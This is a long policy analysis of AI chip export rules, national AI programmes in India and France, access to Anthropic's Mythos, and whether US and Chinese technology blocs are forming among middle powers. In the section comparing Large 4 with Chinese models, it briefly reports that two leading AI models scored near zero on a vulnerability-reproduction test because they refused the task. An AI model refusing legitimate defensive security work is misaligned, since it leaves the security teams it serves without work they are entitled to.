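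YTL Power, whose data-centre business is one of Nvidia's partners, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, another company in the sector, fell by as much as 19 per cent the day after the rule came out. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become choosier. He thought projects that rely mainly on Chinese business or can't show how they would meet the American rules could struggle to find money.

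### How Malaysia's government responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the US rule on AI chips. He accepted that the United States controls the chips, which he called strategic assets, and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted the United States to explain how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. But he refused to accept without evidence that Malaysian tenants had illegally re-exported chips.

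On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist, three of them listed under Malaysia. The Malaysian government had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host these companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. This was notable because Malaysia has long said it recognises only United Nations sanctions.

On 1 December, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He said Malaysia would not accept a similar condition for other companies, and that Chinese firms must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own market.

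The November rule controls who can import advanced chips and which customers can use them. It contains no condition of the kind Anwar described. He was talking about the products of Malaysia's factories and wider negotiations with the United States. Malaysia packages and tests about 13 per cent of the world's chips, so those negotiations matter to it at least as much as data centres do.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule's stricter checks on chip designers also apply to companies that package and test chips for others. A plant in Penang that handles an advanced chip for a Chinese designer may now have to show that the chip isn't meant for a data centre. Even if Malaysia welcomes the Chinese company, as Anwar promised, the plant could break American rules by serving it. The trade agreement could add to the difficulty, because Washington might argue that such a plant undermines its export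 controls.

### Whether alignment secured supply

If political alignment decided who could buy American chips freely, Singapore should have done better than Malaysia. In November it didn't:

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Do local companies need a licence for advanced American chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding signatory | Invited, still considering in October 2026 | Yes, since November 2026 |
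| Philippines | Signatory since April 2026 | Not a signatory | No |
| Malaysia | Not a signatory | Founding signatory | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Indonesia | Not a signatory | Founding signatory | Yes, since November 2026 |

The US government said it introduced the new requirement because of the risk of diversion, and Singapore's signatures had little bearing on that risk. Singapore is a trading centre where companies buy large numbers of chips for use elsewhere, and Megaspeed had its headquarters there. The Philippines has had much less of this trade.

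Singapore's alignment with the United States might still help it with individual licences. Its minister met the responsible American official the day after the announcement, and they agreed to negotiate arrangements for Singapore's users. Singapore does not yet have a written exemption like the one given to G42 and the Emirati government. But if its companies get their chips in weeks while Malaysian companies wait for months, it will have benefited from joining Pax Silica.

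Malaysia's concessions may have delayed American restrictions. It dropped the Huawei project and introduced its permits in 2025, and the restrictions reported that July did not arrive for another 16 months. During that period, its companies could import as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for. It is hard to say how much Malaysia's steps contributed, because there were other factors, including the US administration's long delay in replacing the Diffusion Rule.

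Closer checks on customers would probably do more for either country than another declaration. Singapore has offered to help with such checks. Malaysia could require data centres to record who uses their chips. This would address the American worry directly, but it might drive away some of the Chinese customers who paid for the boom.

Indonesia has been more open than Singapore or Malaysia about wanting to work with both powers. Mari Pangestu hopes it can be "part of both", but it has joined only WAICO. Indonesian companies face the same licence requirement as Singaporean ones, so staying out of Pax Silica has not further restricted Indonesia's access to chips so far.

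Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects companies in the region to find it "progressively harder" to work with both sides until they have to choose. EconoTimes points out that the rule applies to particular shipments and uses and does not require Southeast Asian companies to leave the Chinese market. Each is right about some businesses. A company that rents thousands of Nvidia chips to Alibaba may have to choose by the licence deadline in February 2027, while one that runs a Malay chatbot on SEA-LION does not have to choose.

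Neither country has gained a supply of Chinese chips to fall back on. Malaysia's place in WAICO doesn't give Huawei more chips to sell, and a Malaysian company that bought them would still face the American warning of 2025. Models have been easier to obtain. AI Singapore got Qwen, Gemma and Apertus without its government signing an agreement, and it can keep using the copies it has. A successor to Qwen of the same size would fall far below the size limit in China's draft export controls, so the next version of SEA-LION depends more on whether Alibaba and Google keep publishing models small enough to adapt cheaply.

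## India and France: national AI programmes

India and France have developers that train large models from scratch, whereas Singapore's SEA-LION adapts foreign ones. India's government supports its developers through the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises chips and has selected 20 model projects. France relies mainly on Mistral, a private company in Paris, whose latest model beats some leading Chinese ones at programming but trails several of them overall. Developers in both countries train on American chips. Neither country has a model as capable as the strongest closed American ones, some of which foreigners can use only with special permission.

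### Three aims of sovereign AI

Politicians use "sovereign AI" to describe at least three aims. One is to keep data under national law, so that a foreign government can't demand a hospital's records from the company that stores them. Another is to build models at home, with local engineers and in local languages. The most ambitious is to stop depending on foreign suppliers, so that nobody abroad could stop a service or keep it from growing.

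A country can achieve one of these aims without the others. A ministry that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers keeps its data under national law without building a model. An Indian company that trains a model on Nvidia chips has built it at home, but still depends on the United States to allow further chip sales. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, defines sovereign AI strategies broadly enough to cover all three aims. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an earlier study from the same think tank, which found independence across the whole stack "structurally infeasible for almost any country".

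### The IndiaAI Mission's chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. More than 40 per cent of the budget goes on computing subsidies, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

India's government leaves most of the chip buying to data-centre companies, which bid to supply chips at a low hourly price. It then subsidises the start-ups and researchers who rent them. By August 2026 the companies had supplied more than 38,000 chips, at about ₹65 (70 US cents) an hour for Indian users.

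Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that ten companies offered 18,693 chips in the first bidding round. These included 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s, so Nvidia's share was at least 76.9 per cent. AMD supplied some of the rest, and bidders have also offered chips from Intel, Amazon and Google. All five suppliers are American, so India would still depend on the US government if it switched between them.

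India's programme seems to have more chips than its users are asking for. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. By August the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, enough to run the programme's 38,000 chips for about ten days. That total may leave out chips set aside for the largest models, and some of the 38,000 may not have been running yet. The approved time is still more than three times what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3, so a single well-organised project could do a lot with it.

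Indian officials want the data-centre companies to rent spare chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. The government is also adding 10,000 chips, and this time it will buy five years of chip time itself and pass it on to users. Under the American rule of November 2026, an Indian data centre that rented more than about 758 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence, which limits one source of foreign demand.

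Sahdev thinks the money should go into data instead, because chips soon become outdated and get cheaper every year without India's help. India has 22 officially recognised languages and hundreds of others, and he sees this variety as its real advantage. The weak demand for chips supports his argument, as does Singapore's experience, because text collected for one model can train the next, whatever base model it uses. But cheaper chips wouldn't help India if the United States restricted its supply, so having some already in the country is useful.

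### The models India has funded

The 20 selected projects are 12 large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight small language models. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report on the government's August reply to parliament, lists the ones already launched. They include two models from the start-up Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani, a video generator from Avataar, and multilingual models from BharatGen. The developers keep the intellectual property.

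Sarvam's larger model has about a fifteenth as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It should be cheap to run, because at half a byte per parameter it takes up about 53 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one H100.

There is little public evidence of how good the Indian models are. An official told Business Standard (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026) that some had reached up to 80 per cent of the "capacity" of leading frontier models, but did not name a model or a test. The figure means little without a test, because relative performance varies by task. In CAISI's July results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached 99 per cent of GPT-5.5's score in school mathematics but only 54 per cent in rewriting programs. The government reported that public institutions were deploying 20 AI tools from its competitions, but did not say how many run on Indian models.

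The Indian government was due to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing during a $300 million funding round, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The round valued the company at $1.5 billion.

Indians disagree about whether they need such models. Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the IT company Infosys, has championed India as the world's "use-case capital", which would apply AI widely wherever it came from. Vivek Raghavan warns of "technological colonisation", though he has an interest in the argument because his company, Sarvam, sells an alternative to foreign models. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argues that the American order to suspend Anthropic's best models in June strengthened Raghavan's warning.

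The government has since moved towards his view. In November 2026, officials told Business Standard that they might ask critical national and state departments, particularly in defence and aerospace, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The armed forces are already building language models that run without an internet connection. Such a policy would protect these departments from a sudden cut-off, but it could leave them with weaker tools against attackers who use the best foreign models.

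### Why India joined Pax Silica

India was not among the seven countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. Opposition politicians and commentators asked why the United States had left it out, given India's growing chip industry. India signed on 20 February 2026, the same month as a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Indian goods, so the earlier trade dispute may have contributed to the delay.

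India's own plans explain why it would want to join. It has approved 12 semiconductor projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $18 billion), three of which have started commercial production. These factories need equipment and materials from countries such as Japan and the United States, and the IndiaAI Mission needs American chips. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had also given Indian officials a recent reason to worry about supply, because it put India in the middle tier, with a national cap.

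Joining has brought India no obvious advantage in chip licensing so far. Its companies don't need a licence for ordinary imports, but that exemption doesn't depend on membership.

### Mistral's owners and machines

Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion funding round, which valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML became its largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. American venture capital firms and Nvidia also own shares. Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers, which Brookings sees as a sign of how hard it is for a European developer to operate independently.

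Mistral trained its newest model, Large 4, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. These would need about 11 megawatts at the ratio of chips to power in the Gulf projects. Each chip does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so they match about 9,500 H100s. India's first bidding round alone brought in more H100s than that, though several companies supply them and many users share them. The way India organises its chips, money and researchers therefore probably explains its lack of a model as strong as Large 4 better than the number of chips does.

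### How Large 4 compares with Chinese models

Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Later that month, Chan and Tang wrote that Large 4 outperforms some advanced Chinese models.

That is true for programming. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Large 4 scores 49.8 per cent, ahead of Qwen3.8 Max and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The index averages three tests, on which Large 4 scored 61.7, 59.4 and 28.3 per cent. Mistral also worked with Surge AI, a data company, to have professional annotators rate the models' coding from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it:

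| Model | Developer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.22 |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 3.40 |

Mistral published these results to launch its product, and the gap to the two best Chinese models is small. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports a less flattering score of 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index. This puts Large 4 behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, though it is still the best model from outside the United States and China. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) describes the cost of running Large 4 as its biggest weakness.

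Large 4's best result is in cybersecurity. In one test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. The result therefore doesn't show that Large 4 is more capable. A security team that needs the work done may still reasonably prefer a weaker model that will do it, but attackers can download the same weights.

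### How the two programmes meet the three aims

| Aim | IndiaAI Mission | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Data under national law | Possible for users who run Indian models in Indian-owned data centres | Possible for customers who use Mistral's own European service or run the weights themselves |
| Models built at home | Several released, but with few public test results | Achieved, with a model close to the best Chinese open ones |
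| Independence from foreign supply | Not achieved, because the chips are American | Not achieved, because the chips are American |

The last row does not show an important gain: if the United States stopped selling chips to France, Mistral's existing machines and any downloaded weights would keep working, whereas a French company that relied on a closed American model could lose access to it the same day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about this.

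### The European Union's plans

The European Union wants more computing power of its own. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres called AI gigafactories. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. It hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings notes that the public commitment has shrunk since the first announcement, and that the first sites will probably not open until about mid-2028.

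Public purchasing could matter more. European authorities buy goods and services worth about €2 trillion a year, and half a per cent of that would equal all the public money for the gigafactories. The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June 2026, would have public bodies consider criteria other than price when they buy cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchases.

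That same month, the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration, eleven days after the American order against Anthropic's models. France at first opposed the EU's signing and has not signed on its own behalf. The declaration doesn't stop Europe from building alternatives to American technology. But Brookings warns that the "duplicative initiatives" the State Department's draft letter objected to could also include independent projects by American allies.

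GPPi describes a trade-off for European governments. Supporting their own suppliers gives them more freedom, but it costs more and means using less capable technology for now. American products are better but leave Europe more exposed to pressure. Mistral could fall under both options if it supplied the models for an American export package.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also had access. They could use the model to defend software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100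 million in free credits.

Britain was ahead of the rest of Europe in getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its AI Security Institute was able to test the model early, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that in mid-April Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access within a week.

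Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access. The Next Web reports that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, but no European institution could see the findings. A bank in Frankfurt could therefore have been running software with a serious flaw that an American company already knew about.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Claude Mythos for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided each met Anthropic's security requirements. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) cites a Financial Times list of countries that includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic has not confirmed the list. The named foreign recipients are Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom in South Korea, NATO, and the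 EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. None is French or Indian, so it is unclear whether either government could use the model.

ENISA's case shows that an offer of access may not lead to actual access. Anthropic told the European Commission of its decision to offer access at the end of May, but the two sides still had to agree on the conditions, including how much access the company would have to EU systems. The American order of 12 June then shut down the next version, Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that officials relaxed the order two weeks later but restored access only for selected American organisations.

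ENISA did not begin testing Mythos until about September, and it did not have the newest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission's spokesman had said earlier that it would use new enforcement powers from August to secure access if necessary, IAPP reports. The timing is consistent with those powers having led to the access, but there is no public evidence that they did.

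The present terms are cheaper but still restrictive. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets prices at $8 and $40 and limits the model to organisations that pass a vetting programme. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. A national security agency's data could include descriptions of unrepaired flaws in its own systems, so using the best defensive tool conflicts with keeping sensitive data under national law. Anthropic is preparing an option for customers to store the data themselves.

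Most foreign users don't need Mythos, because the public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The two score almost the same on a test of scientific research (74.6 and 75.3 per cent). The restrictions therefore normally affect mainly cybersecurity and biology. In June 2026, however, the American government withdrew the public version as well.

### The case that middle powers must depend on others

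In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) call countries such as France, India and Britain "AI middle powers", meaning capable states that lack the money, energy and computing power to build the most advanced AI alone. By their figures, the United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's computing power and employ 70 per cent of the top researchers. Other countries mostly rent AI from foreign companies, so their access depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Winter-Levy and Leicht have applied this argument to Germany as well as Britain.

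The essay accepts that a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals or power grids depend on the most advanced models. But the damage would grow as these models spread into essential services. Allies are at risk too, since the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 in a dispute over food standards. The order against Anthropic's models, which came four months after the essay, supports the essay's main point.

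Winter-Levy and Leicht's claim that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled" is true of closed models but too strong in general, because a government can store the weights of Large 4 or Qwen and run them for years. Winter-Levy and Leicht would reply that stored models fall behind and chips wear out, which is also true. The disagreement is about how much a country loses by using the second-best model, and they say the success of any strategy depends mainly on this.

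One paper describes three strategies: Britain is moving closer to the United States, Malaysia is hedging, and France says it wants sovereignty. According to the paper, an underfunded attempt like France's could leave a country in an "unprofitable second tier", close to the frontier without reaching it. The French developer Mistral faces some of that risk, since customers can download Chinese models with higher overall scores for free. Mistral can offer customers a European supplier under European law, but only some will pay for that.

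In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) suggest that middle powers compete at using advanced AI instead of building it. This approach, which resembles Nilekani's plan for India, would probably bring economic benefits sooner. But it would not solve the problem of access, because a country that uses foreign AI more widely has more to lose if its access is cut off.

### Whether a third option is affordable

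The largest American companies spend far more on AI than any middle power can. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in less than a day. India has attracted $15 billion in AI investment, against $757 billion in the United States, according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Chan and Tang that perhaps only the United States and China can build the largest models.

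India and the large European countries can't afford to match the best American models for now, but a model good enough for a tax office or a hospital's records costs much less. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, the 3,800 chips behind Large 4 would cost about $150 million. Staff, buildings, electricity and failed experiments add a lot to that, but these countries could still afford the total.

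At this scale, chip supply is more a political problem than a physical one. Mistral's cluster equals about 0.04 per cent of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, but the American government could block the next order, and no other supplier could easily fill it. Brookings expects that Washington might threaten tighter licence conditions if middle powers built a joint alternative. They would have some protection, because American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. But threatening to withhold these could start the confrontation that the middle powers want to avoid.

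Working together would help countries with funding more than with chip supply. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs and data centres while each country builds its own applications. It recommends concentrating on robots, factories and critical infrastructure, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Japan already has a suitable project, Noetra, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 chips would be seven times the size of the one Mistral used, but Nvidia will supply the chips.

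Such a project would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. Europe's record is also mixed. Airbus succeeded because one company was responsible for building the aircraft and had firm orders for them. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, produced standards and pilot schemes but no real competitor to the American cloud companies. Leicht has argued elsewhere that middle powers should jointly build their own frontier models, which would be even more ambitious.

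The evidence favours national AI models as a limited alternative to American and Chinese ones. France has shown that a middle power can build a model good enough to fall back on, and India has enough chips to try. Neither country can yet replace the strongest closed models for tasks such as finding unknown software flaws, and neither controls its supply of chips. Mistral also needs customers before an emergency, because it has to pay for its next model while Chinese developers give theirs away. European governments could provide that income by buying from Mistral regularly, but few of their current plans require this.

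## Whether the cases show two exclusive blocs

Kazakhstan, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia, India and France all run AI on American chips or plan to. None of them seems to have banned Chinese models, and the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have each built a model starting from Chinese weights. These cases don't show two exclusive blocs, though the Emirates has gone some way towards joining an American one.

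| Country | Chips | Data centres | Models | Groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia, planned; licence needed | "Data center valley", planned | Unclear | Pax Silica and WAICO |
| Emirates | American; no licence for G42 and other listed buyers | G42's campus, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators of the first gigawatt; Microsoft | K2 Think, first built on Qwen; American closed models | Pax Silica |
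| Saudi Arabia | American; licence needed | Humain's own; Amazon and Microsoft, planned | humain-m3, from MiniMax; American and Canadian partners | Not in Pax Silica |
| Singapore | American; licence needed, except by American companies | Local companies and American clouds | SEA-LION, with versions built on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus | Pax Silica; still considering WAICO in October 2026 |
| Malaysia | American; licence needed, except by American companies | About half of capacity serves the Chinese market | Unclear | WAICO |
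| India | American; no licence for ordinary imports | Private companies, with state subsidies for users | Sarvam's and other domestic models | Pax Silica |
| France | American | Mistral's own, in Europe | Mistral's | Pax Silica only through the EU |

### Four tests of a bloc

A country belongs fully to a bloc if it meets four tests:

- One power supplies most of its AI stack, meaning at least two of chips, data centres and models.
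- It cannot use the other power's technology, because it has promised not to or because a supplier or government prevents it.
- Leaving would be costly.
- It acts together with the other members, for instance by enforcing common rules against outsiders.

| Country | One main power | No access to the other's technology | Costly to leave | Acts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Not yet | No | Not yet | No |
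| Emirates | Yes, the United States | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes, for chips | No |
| Singapore | Probably, the United States | No | Yes, for chips and cloud | Partly |
| Malaysia | No | No | Yes, for chips | No |
| India | No | No | Yes, for chips | Partly |
| France | No | No | Yes, for chips | No |

The Emirates comes closest to joining an exclusive bloc because it agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It meets the second test only in part, since the Emirati model K2 Think, released after that promise, was built on the Chinese model Qwen. The other six have made no comparable commitment, although the American warning about Huawei's Ascend chips makes the chips risky to use anywhere.

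Every country that already runs AI on a large scale depends on its chip supplier and would lose a lot by leaving it. That dependence does not make the country a member of an American or Chinese bloc. France would lose as much as Saudi Arabia by giving up Nvidia, yet it has promised the US government nothing about Chinese technology.

Of a bloc's features, common action is the least developed. The Emirates, India and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it doesn't restrict trade. Malaysia acted alone when it told its data centres to avoid Megaspeed, and it did so to protect its own supply. WAICO isn't operating yet, so its founders have no common rules to enforce.

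These seven countries all have something to bargain with, such as money, minerals, land or engineers. Countries with less choice may not follow the same pattern. Russia and Iran, both founders of WAICO, can expect the United States to refuse them advanced chips, so they are closer than any of the seven to losing access to one side's technology. If a Chinese bloc is forming, it consists mainly of countries that the United States won't sell to, and China has few chips to spare for them.

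### Why chips follow politics more closely than models

No other company can fill a large chip order if Nvidia doesn't, so American officials can attach political conditions to a sale. G42 gave up its Chinese hardware to meet such conditions. Alibaba can't withhold the copy of Qwen that AI Singapore has already downloaded, so that copy gives it no similar leverage. Singapore's download also doesn't reduce the supply available to Vietnam.

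Closed models test this explanation. They are software, like Qwen, but their developers can withhold them, as Nvidia can withhold chips. If politics shapes access because suppliers can withhold a technology, it should shape access to closed models too. It did in June 2026, when the US government cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's best models less than two weeks after the company had given partner countries access to Mythos.

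Following politics doesn't mean following membership, however, as the identical licence requirements for Singapore and Malaysia show.

Cloud data centres fall somewhere in between. A provider can close an account, but customers in many countries can choose between American and Chinese providers. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) mapped the data centres of three American and three Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. The American companies were well ahead, but their presence didn't keep the Chinese ones out. The 37 countries in the data had on average 5.9 American "availability zones" (separate clusters of data centres) and 2.6 Chinese ones.

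China has a stronger hold than the United States on the raw materials at the bottom of the AI stack. ORF Middle East (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 60 to 70 per cent and of processing at nearly 90 per cent. China also produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Each government can therefore damage the other's AI industry. But a restriction on gallium wouldn't divide other countries into camps as a chip licence could, because few of them buy the metal.

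### What pushes towards separation

The American limit on serving Chinese customers comes closest so far to an exclusive condition, but it is based on the customer's nationality, so a Malaysian company could still use a whole data centre to run Chinese models.

The State Department's demand that countries choose is broader but has had less visible effect. Kazakhstan ignored it without any known penalty. Some countries may pick a side anyway. Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent route to sovereign AI for many middle powers, because it avoids spreading limited resources over several partnerships. This advice makes sense for a country that needs a lot of compute soon, but less so for one that needs a tax chatbot, which it can build without asking either government.

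China's draft export controls could also reduce the mixing, though perhaps not to China's benefit. If Beijing held back the next generation of open-weight models, foreign users would lose their main alternative to American ones, and many would presumably turn to American or French models. The controls would help build a Chinese bloc only if Beijing gave friendly countries access that it denied to others, but the draft gives no such preference to WAICO's members.

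Closed frontier models could divide countries most sharply. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that two things should guide other governments: how fast the best models improve, and how far ahead they are of open or cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best model can switch to a free one with little loss.

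In the essay's "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is wide. Developers have learned to stop distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and new models have military and hacking abilities far beyond those of Mythos. Washington then has the means and a strong reason to restrict them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly argues that a government that expects advanced AI to decide wars will guard its best systems from third countries as well as its rival.

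The gap of six to eight months that CAISI estimated for the best Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026 gives American models a modest advantage in office work and a larger one in hacking. Better defences against distillation and tighter chip rules could widen the gap, but that wouldn't necessarily produce two blocs. The June order cut off allies along with everyone else, so the division could be between the United States, with a few trusted partners, and the rest of the world.

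### What pushes against it

Olander told CNN that developers in poorer countries may get more use from a cheap Chinese model than from a slightly better one that requires an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud. Open weights add to the appeal, because a government can use the model without having a Chinese company run it.

In Olander's view, companies of any nationality also tend to want several suppliers. American firms use Chinese models too, so if Washington demanded that a Kazakh bank give up Qwen, it would be asking more of the bank than of companies in California.

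Public opinion may make such demands harder to accept. Chan and Tang cite Pew Research Center surveys showing that people in middle-income countries have come to trust China more on AI and its regulation. Public opinion affects what a government can publicly promise Washington, though it does not give the country access to chips.

Middle powers can also make themselves harder to coerce. Brookings suggests that they jointly buy and store advanced chips, keep their software portable between suppliers, and hold open-weight models in reserve. With a stock of chips, a country would feel a sudden cut-off gradually, which would give its government time to negotiate. Stockpiling is expensive, though, because stored chips become outdated.

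Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the period in which the United States can shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking, which gives American officials reason to act quickly. Price, open weights and the habit of using several suppliers lead countries to mix American and Chinese models, but don't give them a supply of advanced chips. Washington could exploit this by licensing chips only to buyers who give up Chinese models. No published rule imposes this condition. It would make exclusive blocs much more likely, though officials would struggle to check that buyers kept to it.

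### Farrell and Newman on the control of hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can turn a commercial network against other countries. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. Once a hub is established, anyone who leaves without the others is worse off, and it is hard to persuade everyone to leave together.

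A government with legal authority over a hub, and with suitable laws and agencies at home, can watch what passes through the hub or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. In 2019 they found that the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. With the internet, the United States could only watch, because it had no legal means of making its internet companies cut off other countries.

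The chokepoint half of the theory fits AI chips and closed models well. A few companies supply nearly everyone, those companies are subject to American law, and BIS has the staff and powers to stop a sale. The order against Anthropic's models suggests that Washington now has the kind of power over closed models that it lacked over internet companies in 2019.

TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* goes further and calls computing power almost a textbook case of both effects. That is true of rented compute, because the cloud operator knows its customers, but much less true of chips that a customer owns. The Megaspeed investigation took two years because Nvidia's position does not let Washington see where every chip is being used.

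Farrell and Newman's theory does not cover open-weight models, as their own account of its limits implies. They give oil as an example of a market with too many sellers for any one government to control. Downloaded weights are even harder to control, because a country has to keep replacing the oil it burns but can keep using its copy of Qwen.

Farrell and Newman also expect governments that overuse a chokepoint to drive others away. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American components, and China responded by reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips. Their later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, adds that the United States now faces the same kind of pressure. China's rare-earth controls are an example. In the 2019 account, the greater danger for Washington would be allies building their own alternatives. Mistral and India's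 domestic models are small steps in that direction, though both still run on American chips.

The original theory describes one dominant hub, whereas AI has two. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked who decides which hub a country uses. A country in conflict with China might have more Chinese data centres if the great powers decided, because Beijing would seek influence there, but it would have fewer if host governments decided. They found that countries in conflict with either power had fewer of that power's data centres, even after allowing for trade. Countries also hosted more data centres from the power they imported more from. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that countries between two hubs have a freedom of choice they would not have with only one.

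Another possible explanation for the result is that cloud companies themselves stay out of hostile countries. The data also come from a single month in 2023, before most of the large AI data centres existed. Singapore's choice of models clearly shows the freedom that the study describes, but there is little sign of it in chips, where the second hub can't yet supply many customers.

### How countries dealt with Huawei's 5G equipment

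From about 2018, the United States pressed other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Their responses depended partly on how much Huawei equipment they already used. Australia and the United States could exclude the company easily, according to Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019), because their national networks had been largely free of Huawei since 2012. Britain had used Huawei equipment since 2005, and removing it would have been very expensive and could have delayed 5G by years.

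Britain banned Huawei from 5G in 2020. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* notes that the reversal followed a change in American rules. The new rules restricted Huawei's supply of chips made with American technology, so British officials could no longer be confident about what would go into its equipment. This pressure on Huawei's chip supply led Britain to ban the company despite the high switching costs that had delayed the break.

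Few governments made a clear public choice. Japan quietly excluded Huawei while denying that it had a ban. Germany restricted the company step by step without formally banning it, and the debate was still going on when Rühlig (2025) used Germany as the main case in a study of Huawei in Europe. Singapore's long consideration of WAICO and Malaysia's three-day Huawei project follow the same pattern. A country could gradually join a bloc without announcing it, so purchases and contracts are better evidence than declarations.

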